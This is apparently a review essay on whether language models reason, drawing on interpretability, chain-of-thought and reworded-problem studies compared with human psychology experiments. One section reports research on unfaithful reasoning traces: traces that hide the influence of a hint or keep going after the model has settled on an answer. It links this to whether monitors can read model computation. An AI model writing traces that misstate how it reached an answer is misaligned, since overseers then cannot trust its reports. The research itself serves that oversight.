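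The correctness of a model's answer doesn't always fully match the soundness of its written reasoning. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, had a physician mark 50 reasoning traces from InstructGPT, a model from 2022. Two of the 16 traces that led to a correct answer contained a mistaken step, and 20 of the 34 that led to a wrong answer contained at least one sound step.

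### A diagnosis that the model didn't write down

Evidence about how a model computes its answer has to come from examining its internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and its top answer was disturbed vision.

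Disturbed vision is a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that fits the other findings. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found that internal features that normally respond to text about the disease were active before the model answered. Features for some rival diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model asked instead about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

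The suppression test shows that the model used the unstated diagnosis to choose its question, rather than going straight from the listed symptoms to another that often appears with them. A probe couldn't have shown this. The change to a gallbladder symptom also suggests that the rival diagnosis could guide the question once the first was suppressed.

This test used a textbook case and a fairly small model, so it doesn't show how models handle harder cases in which cues conflict. Each step could also be a learned association, from the findings to pre-eclampsia and from pre-eclampsia to disturbed vision. A stronger test would add another explanation for the abdominal pain, such as a known gallstone. If the model weighs causes against each other, as a Bayesian network does with asthma and reflux, its representation of pre-eclampsia should weaken and its question might change.

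### How much of this is reasoning

The pre-eclampsia experiment shows that the model represented a disease as an intermediate state and that its output depended on that representation, which is enough for Kornblith. The edited X-rays show only that the COVID-19 networks' scores depended on markers and shoulders. Those networks presumably represented these features internally, but the features weren't signs of the disease.

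The networks that read scans are largely content-specific, like the image classifiers Shea discusses. Nobody has shown that a language model applies one procedure to every disease. A language model can follow such a procedure when a program like Chen and colleagues' lays out the steps, but the result is then partly due to the program.

The mammography systems are more robust on unfamiliar inputs than the COVID-19 networks, although both are convolutional networks. The difference seems to come mainly from what their training data allowed them to learn. Language models diagnose many cases that they can't have memorised, but they often fail to change their answer when a few findings are changed. GPT-5's results on the paired cases are poor by Pantsar's robustness criterion. These results don't show that GPT-5 never reasons, since familiar cues also mislead physicians, and nobody has tested physicians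 on the same pairs.

A language model can write that high blood pressure supports a diagnosis of pre-eclampsia, and in Anthropic's example the findings did lead to that diagnosis inside the model. Boghossian would require the model to draw the conclusion because it took the findings to support it, and no experiment has yet looked for such a state in a diagnostic model. By Buckner's less demanding standard, the model's choice of question is plausibly a practical inference, because the model judged what kind of situation this was and used that judgement to decide what to find out next.

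## What language models compute on the way to an answer

A language model can work towards an answer inside a single pass through its layers, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku used a diagnosis it never wrote down. It can also work in the reasoning trace it writes before answering. Researchers can study a single pass in detail, at least in small models. Traces are easy to read, but they may not describe what the network computed.

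### From a shortcut to a general procedure

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. Each program has 16 lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a line that asks for the value of one variable. To find z, the model has to trace z to q, q to b and b to 8. The chains have one to four steps, and each program contains other chains that don't affect the answer.

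The model's accuracy rose in two jumps. Early in training, it had learned only that the answer is a digit, and about 12% of its answers were right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9% on new programs, wherever the answer was. Someone who saw the model relying on the shortcut halfway through training would have been wrong to expect the finished model to do the same.

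Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out what had changed. They altered the number at the start of a chain, for example from 8 to 3, and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. In the fully trained model, the number usually moves along the chain from line to line in layers 6 to 9, then to the position where the model answers. One attention head helps with both the second and the third step, so the model hasn't learned a separate mechanism for each.

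The model also keeps variable names and their values in different parts of its vectors. The answer changed as intended 92% of the time when the researchers swapped only the part that holds the number, and 87% of the time when they swapped only the part that holds the name. This separation lets the same procedure work for any letter and any digit. The procedure is content-independent in Shea's sense, although the model learned it entirely from examples.

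When the answer is on the program's first line, the finished model still mostly copies it directly. It follows the chain with the general procedure only when that shortcut would fail. This procedure uses roughly one layer for each step, so the model would run out of layers on a long chain.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Wu and colleagues' model had only one task to learn. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a general language model from 2019. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities of C, the right answer, and B. The model gets to C roughly as follows:

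1. Early attention heads favour B, because B followed "all A are" in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice and collect information about it at the position of C.
3. A head in layer 11 lowers the score of the repeated letter.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where C now beats B.

Ablating these heads made the model worse at the task, and keeping them while ablating all the others restored its performance. The same held when numbers replaced the letters, or "each" replaced "all".

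The circuit is content-independent for letters and numbers, but it doesn't quite implement the rule of logic. Kim and colleagues describe it as error correction, unlike a human expert's systematic use of rules. Given the premises "All A are B" and "All C are B", a circuit that only suppressed the repeated B would favour the conclusion "All A are C", which doesn't follow. The study tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so it doesn't show what the model does with invalid ones. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was below 25% on seven of the 15.

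Beliefs about the world interfere with the circuit. When the premises were true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal"), the circuit by itself restored most of the model's performance. When a premise was false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"), the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues also replaced the subject of the syllogism, such as "pilots", which should make no difference. This had almost no effect on syllogisms written with letters, but it clearly reduced the model's average preference for the right answer on those written with words. They suggest that heads carrying world knowledge contaminate the result.

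The 2022 paper *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* found that both people and models tend to judge a syllogism valid when its conclusion is believable. So this effect can't show that a system doesn't reason, unless people don't reason either. The effect was smaller in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 100% with letters, 99% with true premises and 90% with false ones.

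### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Children learn to subtract column by column, borrowing where necessary. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in Llama3-8B and three other language models, using problems like 226 − 68, but instead found what they call a "bag of heuristics".

Patching identified about 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features of a single number, such as whether it is even. Simple rules of this sort described 91% of the important neurons.

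Several neurons together can narrow down an answer that no single neuron works out. For example, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, another results from 140 to 165, and a third results ending in 8. The right answer, 158, is the only result that all three boost.

The model depends on these neurons. Ablating (switching off) all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. Each rule covers many problems, so the model hasn't simply memorised the answers, but it has no exact method either. When it makes a mistake, the relevant neurons usually exist but give the right answer too little support.

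This doesn't rule out transformers learning a proper algorithm. The four models read a number like 226 as a single token, while column subtraction needs separate digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a suitable number format, represents the carry explicitly. According to the paper, this is consistent with the earlier result because the large models' training data didn't require them to learn systematic carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes an intermediate description, in which a language model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it with some error.

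### Why written steps help

A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is. Some problems need more steps in a row than this allows. If someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups many times, tracking the ball through each swap has to start from the result of the one before. A model can get round the limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap. The written token becomes part of the input, so the next pass can start from that result with all of its layers available. With 12 layers and 100 written tokens, a model can perform up to 1,200 layers of work in sequence, provided the tokens carry the results forward.

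*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC<sup>0</sup>, which logic circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Even determining whether a long string has an odd number of 1s is outside this class. With *T* written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a logic circuit with *T* gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length adds much more. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may not find.

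Experiments agree with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early model that solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained to write its steps, but 5.2% when trained to answer directly.

The same limit gives people who monitor AI systems a reason to read traces. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, and they measure how long a computation can be without doing so. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a related measure and found that this hidden depth has grown only slowly in models with public weights. But even if a computation passes through the text, the words may not play the role in it that their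 meaning suggests.

### How training data produces step-by-step solutions

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (October 2026) showed in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that the form of the training examples can determine whether a model works through a problem in steps. They trained copies of one small language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some copies learned from traces that gave each operation and the equation it produced, as in "divide both sides by −4. current equation is 2\*x + 13 = 33". Others were given only the operations, or no trace at all.

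| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Operations and the resulting equations | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| None | 56.4% |

Listing the operations hardly helped. A model that has just written the current equation can choose its next step from the last line or two. Otherwise, it has to work out the current equation from the original problem and every operation so far.

Two further tests suggest that the models use different methods. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from another problem, models trained to write each equation tended to solve the inserted one and ignore what came before. Those models also almost never reached a right answer through wrong steps, but among models that wrote only operations, 16.6% of the correct answers came after incorrect steps, so those answers must have depended on something other than the written derivation.

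The theory behind the experiment explains how a model can learn to solve problems unlike any single training example. Nadgir and colleagues represent solutions as paths through a network of states, such as the successive equations. If *E* is the number of possible transitions between states, then the average number of random examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most

$$\frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

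where covering a path means having seen each of its transitions in some example. Suppose that a type of problem has ten stages, with ten possible states at each, and that any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are ten billion complete paths but only 900 transitions. At most 18,000 examples, on average, would cover 95% of the paths. A model that learned the transitions could then produce billions of solutions that it had never seen.

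A solution can be new as a whole even though every step is familiar, which matters for the claim that models only interpolate between training examples. Each step is still a learned response to a pattern. Nadgir and colleagues therefore treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as two ends of a spectrum, depending on how much earlier text each step relies on.

Working from the latest line makes models more vulnerable to errors. When the researchers replaced some of the models' operations with random ones, which a careful solver could undo, models that wrote every equation lost more accuracy than those that wrote only operations. The equation-writing models tended to carry a mistake in one equation into the next, as a person does after miscopying a line.

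Larger models also seem to rely mostly on recent text. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its normal accuracy on a set of mathematics problems when it had access to only the problem and the last 400 tokens of its trace, although its correct solutions were more than 4,000 tokens long. When it had access to 400 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead of the last 400, it kept 2%.

### Traces from the wrong problem

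If traces help because each step follows from the last, training on traces unrelated to the problem should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used traces from A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Because A\* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a trace.

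In one experiment, researchers trained some models on mazes paired with the correct A\* search traces, and others on mazes paired with traces from unrelated mazes. All the models learned to give the correct path for the maze in the prompt.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
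| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces did better on both kinds of maze, although they never wrote a valid trace. Further training that rewarded only correct paths had a similar effect. It raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% in the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

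Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace's consistent format matters more than its meaning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) draws on these results to argue against treating intermediate tokens as thought. It is still unclear why an irrelevant trace helps, but the extra tokens may give the network more positions at which to work in parallel. Those positions wouldn't help with a long series of dependent steps, because an irrelevant trace doesn't pass intermediate results forward.

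A later experiment fits this explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a manatee. The problems need different numbers of operations, and a program can check each step. Kambhampati, who has described what reasoning models do as approximate retrieval, worked on both this study and the maze study.

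The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because the arithmetic wraps around at 23 and zeros are common.

| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
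| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace. The model that used them solved most short problems, which evidently need no written steps, but did little better than guessing on long ones. The maze result therefore doesn't apply to every task. In this task, the content of the trace matters once a problem is too long for the network to solve in its layers.

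The checker rejected all of the scrambled traces, but they were still useful. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences made almost no difference to accuracy. The scrambled part kept the same names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact, so the model could still get much of the information it needed.

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid one. Invalid traces produced 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. Some of these errors were probably harmless. If two quantities both equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one fails the check but gives the right result. Luck also contributes, since there are only 23 possible answers, but simple luck doesn't explain all of these correct answers. Among the 23-operation problems it didn't solve with a valid trace, the model still got about 30% right, twice the overall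 score for always answering zero.

The study also looked for planning. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a model could just work towards the end. When they asked about a different quantity in the same text, at 20 operations, the share of correct answers with an unnecessary calculation rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra calculations were ones that the old question would have needed. This shows that the habit of working towards the last quantity influences the model, but habit alone is hard to square with the more than 90% of correctly answered problems that still had no unnecessary steps.

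### When large models have already chosen an answer

Researchers can check every step in small models, but people rely on traces that much larger models write in ordinary language. Researchers usually ask whether those traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect the information the model used to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a faithful trace can still be wrong, because the model may have relied on a mistake.

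Some traces clearly omit information that influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint in the prompt. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The hint therefore affected the answer without passing through the written argument.

A trace can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could read the answer long before the trace revealed it. Stopping the model when the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, the reduction was only up to 30%, so the model needed more of the text to reach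 its answer. Traces in which a model reported a mistake or a sudden insight almost always had large changes in the probes' readings, so such reports are linked to changes in the model's internal activity, although they don't show what caused them.

Other studies found the same pattern more widely. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems and found that the main mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation was text written after the model had settled on an answer. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), reasoning steps after that point have little effect on the answer.

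Training helps explain why, because companies often reward a reasoning model for a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that this training can raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the trace. Adding a reward for that dependence, or first training on a small set of expert solutions, improved the traces.

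Defenders of traces reply that most of the failures occur where the model doesn't need to write anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. This fits the theory of serial computation, the word problems, and the difference between easy and hard questions in Boppana and colleagues' study. A trace that the model needs is better evidence of how it reached its answer, but may still omit an influence such as the hint.

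### A proof that nobody could have looked up

A model may have seen the answer to a test question, or something close to it, which isn't possible with a famous unsolved problem. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

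The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

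No proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed in any training data, so Claude can't have retrieved one. The result refutes the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange complete solutions they have seen. It also makes it much harder to argue that they become useless far from familiar examples. Claude may well have known the individual techniques, as a human mathematician would. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

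MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together for months. Other new mathematics needed much less guidance. According to a comparison Torres relays, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

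The proof doesn't show how Claude found its part of the argument. Lean checks only the finished steps, so it would accept the same proof whether Claude had deduced each idea from the last, recognised that two known techniques fit together, or tried many variations until one worked. Trial and error alone is unlikely, because there are far too many possible arguments to try.

Claude might have found the new proof by retrieving pieces of known mathematics and combining them, which could still count as a form of Kambhampati's approximate retrieval. But if approximate retrieval can produce a new proof, the term no longer suggests that the model can't solve new problems. Researchers would need experiments like those on the small models to determine what happened inside Claude, and none seem to have been published for this proof.

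### How the four questions apply to language models

The patching and ablation experiments show that language models' answers depend on intermediate states with representational content. These states represent variables and their values in Wu and colleagues' transformer, the repeated term of a syllogism in GPT-2 Medium, and features of numbers in Llama3-8B. Kornblith would need little more to count this as reasoning. A written trace can also hold such states, but only if the answer depends on the trace.

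The models differ in how much they use the same procedure for all content. The procedure for following a chain of assignments works for any letters and digits, but the model uses its shortcut when it can. The syllogism circuit works best on letters, and beliefs interfere when words replace them. The arithmetic neurons are largely content-specific, because each one applies only to certain numbers.

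Of the trained networks, Wu and colleagues' transformer comes closest to a bare inferential transition. Going from "z = q" and "q = 8" to "z = 8" is a logical step, and the network stores the name and the value in parts of its vectors that researchers can swap separately. The vectors therefore have parts in a fairly clear sense, although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might want more structure than a name paired with a value. Their account can also accommodate the syllogism circuit's failures, since Kim and colleagues have at least partly identified the interfering process.

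The small models become less accurate on unfamiliar problems as the problems get longer. The model trained on correct word-problem traces falls from 98.8% accuracy at 15 operations to 58.0% at 23, well short of robust by Pantsar's criterion. The Riemann proof shows that a much larger model, working with an expert and a proof checker, can succeed on a problem very different from any solved example, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is by itself.

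There is still no evidence that any of these models takes its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense. The word-problem models write "so" before each calculation, but the one trained on swapped traces does too, even though its calculations belong to a different problem.

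## Tests that reword problems, given to machines and to people

Most critics of language models never look inside one. They give a model a familiar problem, change the wording or the size, and try again. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the model was only matching patterns. The argument goes like this:

1. The two versions have the same structure, so the same reasoning solves both.
2. A system that reasoned would therefore do equally well on both.
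3. The model does worse on the changed version, so it wasn't reasoning.

The second step is a claim about all reasoners, and researchers often leave it unstated. People are the only reasoners everyone recognizes as such, so the obvious way to test the claim is to give people the changed problems too. Apple's researchers, who ran the two best-known studies of this kind, tested only machines.

### New names, new numbers and small kiwis

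GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics questions, so models may have seen the answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. This produced 50 sets of 100 questions that take the same steps to solve as the originals.

They tested 25 models, all of them now outdated. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new sets, which suggests that some models had seen the originals. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did, and extra conditions (such as a second price cut during a long phone call) lowered them even more.

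Scores also varied from one new set to another. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Even when only the names changed, Mirzadeh and colleagues saw more variation than they would expect from "a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding". They assumed that such a student's scores would vary less, but they had no student scores for comparison.

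Chance alone would produce a good deal of variation. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of getting each question right, whatever the names are. The standard deviation of the student's score on 100 questions is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 points, and over 50 sets the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. A 12-point gap is therefore no evidence by itself that names or numbers matter.

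They also added irrelevant remarks to problems, and the results are harder to attribute to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered one small model's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview, among the strongest models of the time, also did significantly worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the remark usually didn't help.

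These models had probably learned that a number in a question is there to be used. Children learn this too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils combined the numbers and gave an age.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) made puzzles larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The same method works for any number of disks. The player moves the smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the smaller ones on top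 of it. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, stacking blocks and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat.

In tests where a program checked every move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

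Length also can't explain why Claude did better on some puzzles than others. It was almost perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river puzzle with three actors and three agents, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that river puzzles of this kind are rarer on the web. River puzzles also allow more choices at each move, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

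Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of it written by Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that a list of moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000. The river puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat was too small, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors.

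Those two objections were correct, whether or not they were meant as a joke. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the unsolvable river puzzles. But neither objection explains the failures on smaller puzzles. The moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks and found no answers cut short. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, also found that models had trouble at around eight disks. They attribute the river results to the unsolvable puzzles, but that can't explain every failure, since Claude also failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

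### Slips in long calculations

A solver who knows the rule perfectly can still make a mistake applying it. Suppose each move has a 99% chance of being right and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Because the number of moves doubles with each added disk, this would look like a collapse on a graph against the number of disks, even though the solver is exactly as reliable at nine disks as at five.

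Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits real models badly. They propose instead that tiny errors in attention build up over a long run of similar tokens until they tip the model into a wrong one. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy on a task of length *c* reduces to

$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where *r* measures the noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200, so it stays high for a while and then drops quickly. The general formula fitted Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 well on most of eight tasks, and failed completely in one example. A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. But if errors do come from carrying out the steps, it makes sense that supplying the method didn't help Apple's models.

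Checking also helps, as one would expect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system breaks the task into single moves and catches errors by voting among repeated answers. Because the program around the model organises the steps, the result mainly shows that a language model can apply the rule to one position reliably enough for voting to correct its errors.

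Newer models still have trouble with long calculations. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested small and frontier models on a hidden formula that gives "yes" when an odd number of its terms are true. A model receives the terms found so far and some new examples, and has to find the next term. It must work out how many of the known terms are true for each example, then see which answers those terms leave unexplained. Accuracy collapsed as the list of known terms grew, though later for the frontier models than for the small ones. Accuracy did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

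Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded code. They compare letting a model use it to letting a student use software in an integration exam meant to test understanding of the method. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked why anyone should judge a language model without its usual tools. The exam comparison is somewhat convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, because programs that solve it are widely available online. It is less convincing for Koplow and colleagues' task, where the formulas are random and the model has to work out what the program should do.

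### Riddles with the trick removed

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday. The trick is that his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Princeton researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and divided the same pairs among 100 people.

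| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People did better on the altered riddles, which are mostly easier, but the models surprisingly did worse. In 90.8% of their mistakes on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one, which people seldom did.

The researchers also checked whether memorization explained the mistakes. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and had it continue the text. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model that remembered a riddle better was more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the altered version. This is much stronger evidence of pattern matching than a fall in accuracy alone, because it links the mistakes to memorization.

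However, the people had pen, paper and unlimited time, while the models had to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation with their thinking modes off. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which used 149 altered versions of well-known logic puzzles, suggests that thinking modes matter. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace first, solved 29.5%. GPT-4o solved only three that o3 didn't. Since these are different models, the traces may not explain the whole gap, and 59.7% is still a poor score. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy and usually stopped looking for a trick when there was none, so some models have this weakness more than others.

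### The same argument applied to people

Psychologists were rewording problems for people long before language models existed. In Peter Wason's selection task (1968), people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Typically, fewer than one person in ten gets it right, and many choose E and 4.

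Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stood for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three-quarters of participants correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. If performing differently on the two versions proved a lack of reasoning, most people would count as unable to reason.

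Some psychologists reply that these are different problems, since one is about whether a rule is true and the other is about who is breaking it. They may be right. If so, a researcher who rewords a problem for a machine has to show that the new version is the same problem, not just that it has the same logical form.

Syllogisms show a similar effect. The premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that statement is true. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) measured how often people accepted each kind of conclusion.

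| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Belief strongly influenced which conclusions people accepted, but they still accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones, whether the conclusions were believable or not. They were responding to both content and structure. A model whose accuracy falls when the content changes could also be responding to both.

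Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon (1985) tested people on reworded versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They replaced the disks and pegs with monsters passing globes to one another. The hardest version took about 16 times as long to solve as the easiest.

Expertise can depend on familiar patterns too. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess positions to players for five seconds and had them rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage. The master had learned thousands of common groupings of pieces, and random positions contain few of them. The experiment tested memory, so it doesn't show how masters choose moves, but its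 results aren't usually taken as evidence that masters can't reason about chess.

### Everyday cause and effect

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan tested people and machines on the same questions, then examined the internal workings of some of the machines. The study used 433 short scenes, each with two possible completions. One example is "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets…", with "warmer" and "colder" as the choices. The 142 people chose the right completion 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

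People's accuracy depended on details that shouldn't matter. When coffee was on the table, 79% correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the scene had stew instead. People were also better at working out where Milwaukee was than where a painting was after Ali turned around.

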